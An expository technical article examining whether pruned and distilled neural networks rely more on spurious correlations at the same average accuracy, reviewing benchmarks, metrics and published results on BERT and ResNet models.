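# Why pruned and distilled neural networks rely more on spurious correlations at the same average accuracy

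## Compression, shortcuts and the claim to be examined

Model compression turns a trained neural network into a smaller one that does the same job with less memory and computation. Pruning deletes parts of the network, while knowledge distillation trains a second, smaller network to imitate the first. Engineers mostly judge the smaller model by its average accuracy, the share of correct answers on test data from the same source as the training data. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers on pruning, reports 10- to 100-fold reductions in model size without significant loss of accuracy.

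A network can get most inputs right by using a cue that only tends to accompany the correct answer. Inputs where the cue is misleading are often too rare for errors on them to change average accuracy much. Several research groups have reported that pruned and distilled networks fail on these rare inputs more often than the networks they came from, even where average accuracy is nearly the same. The question is why compression would preserve average accuracy but reduce accuracy on these inputs.

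Most of the evidence concerns classifiers that are small by present standards. Studies of text usually use BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights that researchers fine-tune (train further) on one task at a time. Studies of images usually use convolutional networks from the ResNet family.

### Pruning

A network computes its output using a large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts. Pruning removes some of them, usually by fixing them at zero. The share removed is the sparsity, so a network at 60% sparsity keeps 40% of its weights.

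Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, either across the whole network or layer by layer. Trained weights tend to cluster around zero, so even a low threshold can remove most of them. The selection depends only on the weights and uses no training examples, so it doesn't account for which inputs a given weight helps with. After pruning, the remaining weights are no longer the best values for the smaller network, so practitioners retrain it. Many alternate between pruning a little and retraining. The retraining normally uses the original training data, including its misleading cues.

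Structured pruning removes whole components, such as neurons, filters in an image network, or attention heads (the parallel units a language model uses to relate the words of a text to each other). This leaves a smaller dense network that runs well on ordinary hardware. Pruning individual weights instead leaves scattered zeros, so the software must store the position of every remaining weight. Structured pruning does, however, allow less choice in what to remove. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) applied both methods to BERT. For structured pruning, they ranked attention heads by their importance to the model's predictions and removed 28 of the 144. They pruned during fine-tuning, separately for each task.

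In the typical curve that Hoefler and colleagues sketch, accuracy may climb slightly at first as sparsity rises, then stays roughly level over a long range, and finally drops quickly. The claim about shortcuts concerns the level range.

### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its standard form. The large network is the teacher and the small one the student. For each input, a classifier produces one score per class (a logit), and a function known as the softmax converts the scores z into probabilities q:

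qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The number τ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it pulls the probabilities closer together. Suppose a teacher's score for "waterbird" exceeds its score for "landbird" by 6. At τ = 1 it assigns waterbird a probability of 99.8%, and at τ = 4 about 82%. The ranking is unchanged, but the softened probabilities show the gap between the teacher's scores much more clearly, and the student can learn from that gap. Hinton and colleagues argue that the relative probabilities of the wrong answers contain much of what the teacher has learned. For example, an image of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far more likely to be mistaken for that than for a carrot. A task with two classes has only one wrong answer, so a soft target contains only the teacher's degree of confidence.

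The student's training loss mixes the correct labels with the teacher's outputs. In the notation of Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, with the terms written out, it is

L = (1 − α) · CE(y, q) + α · KL(p^τ ‖ q^τ)

CE is the cross-entropy between the correct label y and the student's ordinary probabilities q, the usual loss for training a classifier. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q^τ are from the teacher's p^τ, both softened at temperature τ. It is zero when they match. The weight α ranges from 0, where the student learns only from the labels, to 1, where it learns only from the teacher's outputs.

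Two details affect how to interpret a published value of α. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the soft targets. They also multiplied the softened term by τ² because its gradients shrink in proportion to 1/τ². Without this correction, raising the temperature increases the relative influence of the labels. At very high temperatures, minimizing the softened term is nearly the same as matching the teacher's logits directly, after subtracting the average logit for each input. At lower temperatures, classes that the teacher scores far below average have little effect on the term.

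The transfer set is the set of inputs on which the student is trained to imitate the teacher. These inputs need no labels if α = 1 and can come from anywhere, but they are usually the teacher's training set.

All this describes task-specific distillation, in which the teacher already performs the task and the student copies its answers. In task-agnostic distillation, the student first imitates a general language model on general text, and the engineer then fine-tunes it on labels for a particular task. DistilBERT and MiniLM, two 66-million-weight models derived from BERT, are of this kind. A task-agnostic student need not be trained on any outputs from a teacher trained on the task, so it has no direct way to inherit what a fine-tuned BERT has learned about avoiding a misleading cue in that task.

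### Shortcuts and groups

A set of bird photographs, labeled by type of bird, might show most waterbirds in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The bird is the core feature, since it determines the label. The background is a spurious attribute, which means that it correlates with the label in the training data without determining it. A shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the label from the spurious attribute, such as labeling any bird in front of water a waterbird.

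Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are bias-aligned, meaning the shortcut gives the right answer. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are bias-conflicting, meaning the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built this dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* and named it Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, placing 95% of each bird type on the matching background. The background alone therefore predicts 95% of the training labels. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so getting all of them wrong lowers a network's average training accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points. In the test set, the researchers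 split each bird type evenly between the backgrounds to measure accuracy on the rare groups properly. When they report average accuracy, they weight the groups back to their training proportions.

### The other benchmarks

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell whether the hair is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender, because just 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

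MultiNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote much of the material, and their contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Sagawa and colleagues treat the presence of one of these negation words in the hypothesis as the spurious attribute, and combining it with the three labels gives six groups.

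In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data, tracks eight identities, including female, Muslim and Black. Combining each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 overlapping groups. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) evaluates models on those 16 groups, but for training with group labels it uses four, formed by combining the toxicity label with whether a comment mentions any identity. Lee and Lee also define the spurious attribute as the mention of any identity, so two worst-group figures for CivilComments may not refer to the same groups.

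The remaining benchmarks are out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets. Researchers train a model on an ordinary dataset, then test it on separate examples where the correlation from the training data is absent or reversed.

HANS tests whether models trained on MultiNLI rely on word overlap, the shortcut of answering "entailment" when the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. The shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. They generated 30,000 test pairs from templates, covering the general rule and two narrower versions of it (for unbroken stretches of the premise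 and for complete grammatical units). Each pair is labelled either entailment or non-entailment. Half the pairs fit the rule and half break it, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores 50%.

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The wording of a claim often gives away the label, so a model can guess it without reading the evidence. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) introduced symmetric test pairs to prevent this. According to *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), every claim and every piece of evidence in these pairs appears with each label, so guessing from the claim alone is no better than chance. Du and colleagues use two versions of this test set, each with 712 examples.

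PAWS, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling, tests models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The questions in each pair have most of their words in common, whether or not they mean the same thing. Du and colleagues train on QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, and test on 677 PAWS pairs derived from QQP and 8,000 from Wikipedia.

### Three ways to train

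Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training: it minimizes the average loss over all training examples.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) computes the average loss within each group and minimizes the largest average. It requires a label for the spurious attribute on every training example. A network large enough to fit every training example has almost no training loss in any group, so group DRO has nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine it with early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights.

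Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, avoids most of the group labelling. It trains a network briefly with ERM, collects the training examples that this network gets wrong, and then trains a second network on data that repeats those examples many times. The method relies on these errors being mostly bias-conflicting examples. It needs group labels only for a small validation set, used to choose settings such as the number of repetitions.

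A teacher trained with group DRO or JTT to a worst-group accuracy close to its average is a debiased teacher.

### The claim in four premises

The statement that compressed networks rely more on spurious correlations at the same average accuracy bundles together several things that can fail separately:

1. The larger model relies less on the shortcut than a small network with ordinary training does.
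2. Compression keeps average accuracy.
3. The compressed model relies more on the shortcut than the larger model it came from.
4. Compression, and not merely small size, is the cause.

If premise 1 is false, the teacher has nothing to pass on. The premise holds more or less by design when the teacher is debiased, which is the case Lee and Lee start from. If the teacher was trained by ERM on the same skewed data, the premise has to be tested, because the teacher may itself rely heavily on the shortcut.

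Premise 2 keeps the claim from being trivial, because a network that has become worse at everything will also be worse on bias-conflicting examples, even if it doesn't rely more on shortcuts. How close two averages must be to count as "the same" is a judgement, and some studies are stricter than others.

Premise 3 depends on how one measures reliance, whether by worst-group accuracy, by accuracy on an OOD set or by some ratio of gaps.

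Premise 4 requires a control that many experiments lack, an uncompressed network of the same size. Du and colleagues include two candidates alongside DistilBERT and MiniLM, all with 66 million weights. One is a six-layer model pretrained from scratch. The other is the first six layers of BERT, a less clean control because it starts from the larger model's weights. For a pruned network, the natural comparison is a small dense network or one that was sparse from the start of training. If the uncompressed network of equal size relies on the shortcut just as much, then small size is enough to explain the difference, and pruning or distillation only failed to reduce that reliance.

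## What it means to rely more on a shortcut at the same average accuracy

Only 0.85% of CelebA's training images show blond men. Suppose a network labels 90% of blond men correctly before compression and 60% afterwards, while its accuracy on everyone else stays the same. If blond men make up the same share of the test images, average accuracy falls by 0.0085 × 30, or about 0.26 percentage points. If accuracy on all the other images instead rose by about a quarter of a point, the average would not change.

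A drop of that size is easy to attribute to chance. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, can end with slightly different accuracies. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained BERT with ten seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on the ordinary validation data of MultiNLI (MNLI). An engineer who sees average accuracy drop by a quarter of a point after pruning therefore has little reason to investigate.

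Worst-group accuracy can also change this much without any compression. Sagawa and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s on CelebA with ERM, one for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and the other for one. The first averaged 94.8% on the test set and the second 94.6%, but their worst-group accuracies were 41.1% and 25.0%. A fair comparison between a network and its compressed version therefore has to keep training length and similar settings fixed. Because longer training can raise OOD accuracy, Du and colleagues trained all their models for five epochs at one learning rate.

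### Worst-group accuracy, spurious gap and relative bias

Lee and Lee explain that researchers treat worst-group accuracy as a measure of shortcut reliance because a model that classifies ducks on grass as well as ducks on water presumably isn't using the background. Poor accuracy on ducks on grass is weaker evidence that a model is using the background, since it could also result from having few such images in training or from those particular photographs being difficult.

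The smallest group also gives a noisy estimate. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men among 19,962 images, according to *ExMap* (2024), so misclassifying one more of them lowers worst-group accuracy by 0.56 points. If the true accuracy is 60%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. A fall from 90% to 60% would still be clear, but a fall from 63% to 60% could easily be sampling error. The worst group can also change between the original and the compressed network, and then the two accuracies are measured on different images.

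The spurious gap is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution (OOD) or worst-group accuracy. It partly accounts for how good a model is overall, but it can widen without any loss of OOD accuracy. If one model scores 80% in distribution and 60% out of distribution, and a second scores 84% and 60%, the gap grows from 20 to 24 points. The second model might have gained its four points by using the shortcut more, or by learning something useful that the OOD set doesn't test, and the gap would be the same either way. The gap can also shrink when a model gets worse on both sets. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% in distribution and from 60% to 55% out of distribution, the gap drops from 30 to 25 points.

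Du and colleagues use relative bias, which first expresses each gap as a proportion of in-distribution accuracy:

Δ = (in-distribution accuracy − OOD accuracy) / in-distribution accuracy

relative bias = Δ(compressed) / Δ(original)

Their BERT-base scored 84.2% on MNLI and 59.8% on HANS, the test of the word-overlap shortcut. With 40% of its weights pruned, it scored 84.0% and 54.7%. The calculation is then:

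Δ(original) = (84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2 = 0.290

Δ(compressed) = (84.0 − 54.7) / 84.0 = 0.349

relative bias = 0.349 / 0.290 = 1.204 (using unrounded values)

The proportional gap is thus about 20% larger after pruning. However, dividing by in-distribution accuracy doesn't remove the faults of the plain gap. Relative bias is 1.14 when accuracy changes from 80/60 to 84/60, even though OOD accuracy stays the same, and 0.94 when it changes from 90/60 to 80/55, even though OOD accuracy falls by five points. Relative bias is safest to use when the two averages are almost equal, as they are here, and even then the OOD accuracies should appear beside it.

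### Scores near chance

On HANS, random guessing and always following the shortcut both score 50%. BERT-base scores 9.8 points above that and the pruned model 4.7, so pruning removed slightly more than half of BERT-base's advantage over chance. The relative bias of 1.204 makes the loss look smaller because its formula also counts the 50 points that a model can get without understanding the sentences.

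The same floor limits how large relative bias can become. A compressed model with 84.0% accuracy on MNLI and exactly 50% on HANS would have a relative bias of only about 1.40, despite performing at chance on HANS. Near the floor, relative bias can even fall as the model gets worse. When Du and colleagues raised sparsity from 60% to 70%, HANS accuracy fell from 52.8% to 52.2%, but MNLI accuracy fell further, from 83.4% to 81.8%, so relative bias fell from 1.266 to 1.249. If the original model already scores 50%, the test can detect almost no further harm from compression.

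Overall accuracy on HANS combines pairs on which the shortcut is right with pairs on which it is wrong, and models can score very differently on the two. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI and reported the two accuracies separately for each of three versions of the overlap rule. Mean accuracy was between 96% and 99% where the rule gives the right answer, but 28%, 5% and 13% where it gives the wrong one. An overall score in the fifties can therefore be an average of near-perfect and very poor results. If the models of Du and colleagues also got about 98% of the pairs right where the shortcut works, their overall scores of 59.8% and 54.7% imply accuracies of about 22% and 11% on the half where it fails. These are estimates, but they show the change more clearly than the overall scores do.

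Accuracy on the bias-conflicting half isn't enough either, because a model can raise it by answering "entailment" less often. The 100 BERT runs were tested on sentences with conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists". The models got 45% of such pairs right on average, their best result on any type of pair where the overlap rule fails. But they got only 83% right on the matching type where entailment does hold, their worst result among the types where the rule works. Some of the apparent success probably comes from answering "entailment" less often for sentences with conjunctions in general.

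The floor can differ from 50% because it depends on how the test set was built. If a model treats every pair with many shared words as a paraphrase, its accuracy on those pairs equals the share that really are paraphrases. BERT-base scored 34.7% on the PAWS pairs taken from QQP.

### Differences between random seeds

The 100 BERT models differed only in the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the HANS pairs that break the general overlap rule ranged from 5% to 55%. On the simplest type of these pairs, where the subject and object swap places, scores ranged from 0% to 66%. Two uncompressed models trained the same way can therefore differ far more on these pairs than Du and colleagues' original and pruned models differ on HANS as a whole.

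The models may fall into two groups rather than vary smoothly around one typical solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes earlier work by Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that the models that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and the models that failed on them lie in separate basins of the loss. Roughly speaking, training settles into one of two kinds of solution that fit MNLI equally well. A single original network and a single pruned one might end up in different basins by chance.

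Overall HANS accuracy varies less than accuracy on its most unstable category. Zhou and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for BERT-base over their ten seeds. To find the cause, they split the variance of accuracy over N test examples into two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

Here Cᵢ is 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 otherwise. The first part is the variation that would remain if the model's errors on different examples were independent. The second comes from examples whose answers change together. As standard deviations, the first part was 0.10 points on HANS and the second was 1.51. HANS contains many pairs built from the same sentence template, so when a model's answer to one pair changes, its answers to hundreds tend to change too. Training more models would make the score more reliable, but generating more pairs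 from the same templates would not.

By a rough estimate, seed noise is unlikely to explain the fall from 59.8% to 54.7%. Du and colleagues report averages over three runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The fall of 5.1 points is about four times that. This estimate assumes that pruned models vary no more than unpruned ones, and the 1.5 points comes from a different laboratory's training runs. With three runs, a difference of one or two points on HANS would be too small to rule out seed noise.

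How the checkpoint is chosen can also shift the scores. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to choose the best checkpoint and tested on the rest. Mean accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 61.6% when they chose by MNLI accuracy, while the variation between seeds hardly changed. A compressed model chosen by MNLI accuracy would therefore look worse than an uncompressed one chosen by HANS accuracy, even if compression had no effect.

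Image classifiers seem to vary less, though they show the same pattern. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied, excluding noise from the finite test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which uses drawings instead. Jordan leaves open why variation grows when the test data differ from the training data.

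### Effective robustness

A less accurate model usually does worse on an OOD set as well, for reasons that need have nothing to do with a particular shortcut. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to allow for this. They tested 204 ImageNet models and fitted a curve to the 78 that had ordinary training. The curve, β, predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test set from its accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is the distance between its actual and its predicted accuracy:

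effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

On ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by ImageNet's original procedure, the curve fitted almost perfectly. If compression moves a network down along this curve, the network has lost accuracy in the usual way, and only a fall below the curve needs further explanation. When two models have the same in-distribution accuracy, β is the same for both, so the difference in their effective robustness equals the difference in their OOD accuracy. Correcting for in-distribution accuracy matters when the averages are close but unequal, which is usually the case in compression studies.

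Two uncompressed models in the study by Du and colleagues give a very rough estimate of how BERT's HANS accuracy changes with its MNLI accuracy. BERT-base scores 84.2% on MNLI and 59.8% on HANS, while the six-layer model pretrained from scratch scores 81.6% and 52.2%. A straight line between them falls by about 2.9 HANS points for each MNLI point. At 40% sparsity, BERT-base lost 0.2 points on MNLI, which on this line corresponds to a loss of 0.6 points on HANS, but it actually lost 5.1. Two models are far too few to fit a reliable line, but the slope would have to be almost nine times steeper to account for the whole loss.

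A better curve for HANS may be hard to obtain. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the curve for ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance, and scores rose steeply among more accurate models. HANS scores also have a floor, so a curve fitted to strong models could predict impossible scores for weak ones. Among the 100 BERT runs, models with nearly the same MNLI accuracy had very different scores on part of HANS, so the curve can at best describe averages over many runs.

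A model can have high effective robustness without having high OOD accuracy. In the ImageNet study, models trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes scored on average 6.7 points above the curve on a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames. But ResNet-50 models with robustness training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the standard model, because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy.

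### Changing or hiding the spurious attribute

All these measures infer reliance on the shortcut from accuracy on different sets of examples. A more direct test keeps the example the same and changes only the spurious attribute. Waterbirds suits this test because its birds are cut-outs that can go onto any background. An experimenter can put the same bird on land and on water and count how often the predicted label changes. The label never changes if the classifier ignores the background and always changes if it uses only the background. Since each bird appears on both backgrounds, it doesn't matter whether some birds are harder to recognize than others.

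The experimenter can also compare the logits, the scores a network uses to choose its answer. If moving a bird from land to water raises the waterbird score relative to the landbird score by 1 in the original network and by 3 in the compressed one, the background has gained influence, even if neither network changes its answer. This comparison is still informative when accuracy is already as low as it can go. But a large shift in the scores may cause no errors, so worst-group accuracy is still needed.

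Hiding part of the input is a cruder alternative. Accuracy with the bird covered shows how well the model can classify from the background alone, and accuracy with the background covered shows how well it can classify without that cue. The equivalent in fact-checking is to give the model only the claim, without the evidence. However, a grey patch or a missing sentence is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail because the input is strange. Pasting birds onto new backgrounds largely avoids this problem in Waterbirds, because the training images were made the same way.

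Such a clean intervention isn't possible on CelebA, because editing a face to change its apparent gender alters many properties at once. Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO without the gender labels, using labels for lipstick and four other attributes unrelated to the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy over the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% with ERM. Lipstick is evidently a proxy for much of what the gender label captures in these photographs, so removing one visible sign of gender would leave others for the network to use.

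### Other failures that look similar

Misclassifying blurred or noisy images is a different weakness from relying on a shortcut. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to such artificial changes only weakly predicted, at best, robustness to differences between real image collections. Evidence that pruning makes a network more sensitive to noise therefore doesn't show that the network relies more on backgrounds. Lower accuracy on most of the real image collections in their study wouldn't show this either, because those collections change many things at once and have no single spurious attribute.

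Compression can also affect some groups more than others when there is no shortcut to follow. In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) measure this with the excess accuracy gap, which is the accuracy a group loses through pruning minus the accuracy lost overall. When they pruned a network that predicted race from photographs to 90% sparsity and retrained it in the ordinary way, accuracy on the training data fell about 10 points more for the category "Others" than it did overall. Race was both the label and the group, so this gap is between classes and involves no separate spurious attribute.

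In the imagined example, accuracy among blond men falls from 90% to 60% while the average stays the same, so the excess accuracy gap is 30 points. The gap would be the same whether the network relied more on the shortcut or had only become worse at recognizing blond hair in that group. Comparing groups that share a label helps to distinguish these two possibilities. If pruning lowers accuracy equally for waterbirds on water and on land, the network has become worse at recognizing waterbirds. If it lowers accuracy only for waterbirds on land, the background is a plausible cause.

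Rarity can still produce that second pattern, because a network may handle scarce examples badly whatever makes them scarce. Sagawa and colleagues found a sign of this in a Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and a strong penalty on large weights. The model's accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, while the drop for the largest group was 1.0 point. The training method had worked against the shortcut, but the network still had very few images of waterbirds on land to learn from.

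In a task with two classes, the wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the shortcut caused the error. A network that misclassifies a waterbird on land must answer "landbird", which is also the answer the shortcut gives. A better test is to move the same bird onto water. If the network now gets it right, the background caused the error, and if it still gets it wrong, the bird itself was hard to classify. Errors on MultiNLI are more informative because it has three labels. When a network misjudges an entailed hypothesis that contains "never", the negation shortcut would explain the answer "contradiction" but not "neutral".

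## What pruned networks lose

Early research on what networks lose when pruned looked at difficult images in general, whether or not they contained a misleading cue. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity to separate the effect of pruning from differences between random seeds. They used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on CelebA and a wider ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training.

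On ImageNet, average accuracy fell from 76.7% without pruning to 75.0% at 70% sparsity and 72.6% at 90%. The researchers tested whether each of the 1,000 classes had changed in accuracy by a different amount from the average. At their 5% significance level, about 50 classes would show a significant difference by chance. At 30% sparsity 68 classes did, which isn't many more, but 372 did at 70% and 637 at 90%. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical gain was much smaller than the typical loss.

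### Pruning Identified Exemplars

To find the images that pruning affects most, Hooker and colleagues compared the predictions of the pruned and unpruned networks. The modal label of an image is the class that the most networks predict for it. A Pruning Identified Exemplar (PIE) is an image whose modal label among the unpruned networks differs from its modal label among the networks pruned to a given sparsity. The definition doesn't depend on the correct label, so some PIEs are images whose modal label was wrong before pruning and correct after it.

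The ImageNet test set contained 1,819 PIEs at 30% sparsity and 5,136, about a tenth of the images, at 90%. Rounding the weights to 16-bit numbers instead of pruning them left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.65%, but still produced 2,019 PIEs. About 2,000 PIEs may therefore reflect close votes, and only higher counts clearly show an effect of pruning. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, 2.2% of images were PIEs at 90% sparsity.

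PIEs are hard for unpruned networks too. The unpruned ResNet-50 correctly classified 39.8% of the PIEs identified at 90% sparsity, compared with 81.2% of the other images. This is partly a result of how PIEs are defined, because a modal label changes most easily when the networks already disagree.

To learn what the images had in common, the researchers showed 85 volunteers a mixture of 1,230 PIEs and other ImageNet images without telling them which were which. The volunteers judged that 44% of the PIEs required a fine distinction between similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. They found several objects in 59% of the PIEs and 40% of the others, and judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the others. A changed answer to a mislabelled image may not be a loss, and *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) also warns that not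 every image found this way is a problem. None of these properties is a spurious attribute. The two kinds of crab, for example, are hard to tell apart because the core feature is subtle, so a network can get worse at distinguishing them without relying more on a shortcut.

Hooker and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on artificially corrupted images. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 5% of its original value on ordinary images, by 8% on images with altered brightness and by 40% on images with impulse noise (from 42.2% to 25.3%). The paper's main text gives the 40% figure for shot noise, but the appendix table lists the fall for shot noise as 30%. The pruned networks lost much more accuracy on both types of noise than on ordinary images, but sensitivity to noise isn't the same as reliance on a spurious correlation.

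The same networks scored 0.89% without pruning and 0.36% at 90% sparsity on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. That is a relative fall of 60%, but it is a drop from only about 67 correct answers to 27, and scores this close to zero are weak evidence of what pruning removed.

### Blond men and planted cues

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) trained ResNet-18 networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA and compared their errors by gender, the dataset's known spurious attribute. Average accuracy was 94.73% without pruning and 93.39% at 95% sparsity. The error rates below are means over ten networks.

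| Group | Errors without pruning | Errors at 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 62.65% | 67.92% |
| Blond women | 19.09% | 26.78% |
| Men who are not blond | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Women who are not blond | 4.12% | 4.39% |

"Characterising Bias in Compressed Models" concludes that compression amplifies existing bias, and emphasizes the third row. The rate at which the networks mistook men who weren't blond for blond rose by about 50% in relative terms, compared with 6% for women. But a network that relied more on the correlation between being male and not being blond would make this mistake less often. Most of the increase came from men whom CelebA does not label as young, for whom the rate doubled from 1.12% to 2.25%. The networks might have mistaken grey or white hair for blond, but the study didn't test this.

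Worst-group accuracy fell by 5.3 points, or nine or ten of the 180 blond men in the test set, and the spurious gap grew from 57.4 to 61.3 points. But accuracy on blond women fell more, by 7.7 points, so the difference between the two blond groups narrowed from 43.6 to 41.1 points. The difference between the other two groups also narrowed slightly. These results suggest that the pruned networks became worse at recognizing hair colour in general, with no sign that they relied more on gender.

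Hooker and colleagues also report that images with rare attributes are over-represented among those on which pruned and unpruned networks disagree. Their CelebA counts need caution, however, because the published count of 8,754 disagreements, or 44% of the test set, is higher than the average error rates allow. When the modal labels of the pruned and unpruned networks differ in a two-class task, one label must be wrong, which means at least half the networks in that group made an error. Given average error rates of 5.3% without pruning and 9.0% at 99% sparsity, the modal labels could differ on at most 29% of the images.

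A different pruning procedure produced much less harm. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, also used ResNet-18 on CelebA, but they trained for longer and pruned the smallest weights across the whole network instead of layer by layer. Their networks predicted all 40 CelebA attributes at once. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% without pruning to 91.3% at 95% sparsity and 91.5% at 99%, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain any increase in bias.

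They measured bias amplification, which compares the network's predictions with the true labels. For an attribute that is more common among men, it is

bias amplification = (share of men among faces predicted to have the attribute) − (share of men among faces that really have it)

Bias amplification above zero means that the network exaggerates the link between the attribute and gender. It increased slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity. Above 95%, it increased more, without a loss of average accuracy. When the researchers trained a separate network for each attribute, pruning made little difference to bias amplification for gender, but the unpruned networks already had more of it than jointly trained ones. For the attribute "oval face", it was about 0.15 with separate training and 0.04 with joint training.

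Gender in photographs comes with many other visible differences, so Iofinova and colleagues also tested an artificial cue. They turned images grey or added a small yellow square, mostly to training images with a positive label. For blond hair and smiling, the split was 95% positive to 5% negative. They distributed the cue evenly in the test set. Bias amplification rose substantially in every network, pruned or not, which confirms that the networks learned to use the cue. Pruning increased it only slightly, for example on smiling and big noses. Because the researchers controlled the spurious attribute, this experiment is close to a direct test of the claim, and it suggests that the effect of pruning on image classifiers can be small.

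### Pruned BERT models

The language results are stronger. Du and colleagues pruned BERT-base by weight magnitude while fine-tuning it on three tasks. The table lists accuracy in percent on each task's ordinary test set, then on its out-of-distribution sets.

| Test | 0% sparsity | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 81.8 |
| HANS | 59.8 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
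| FEVER | 86.2 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| Symmetric v1 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 56.6 |
| Symmetric v2 | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| PAWS (Wikipedia) | 48.9 | 47.2 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 45.4 |
| PAWS (QQP) | 34.7 | 33.5 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 30.7 |

The clearest result is at 20% sparsity, where accuracy on MNLI was 0.2 points higher than without pruning but accuracy on HANS was 4.3 points lower. The unpruned model's HANS score doesn't seem to have been unusually high by chance, because the ten BERT-base runs by Zhou and colleagues averaged 61.6%.

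The comparison is harder to interpret at 70% sparsity because MNLI accuracy also fell, by 2.4 points according to the pruning table. The paper's text gives 1.9 points, but that is the figure for DistilBERT. Du and colleagues stopped at 70% in these comparisons because beyond it training became unstable and ordinary accuracy dropped sharply.

The evidence from fact-checking is weak. At 40% sparsity, accuracy on the two symmetric sets fell by 1.7 and 0.5 points. Each set has 712 examples, so a single score has a standard error of almost two points from sampling alone. Comparing models on the same examples reduces that error, but the study reports neither the paired results nor the variation between its three runs.

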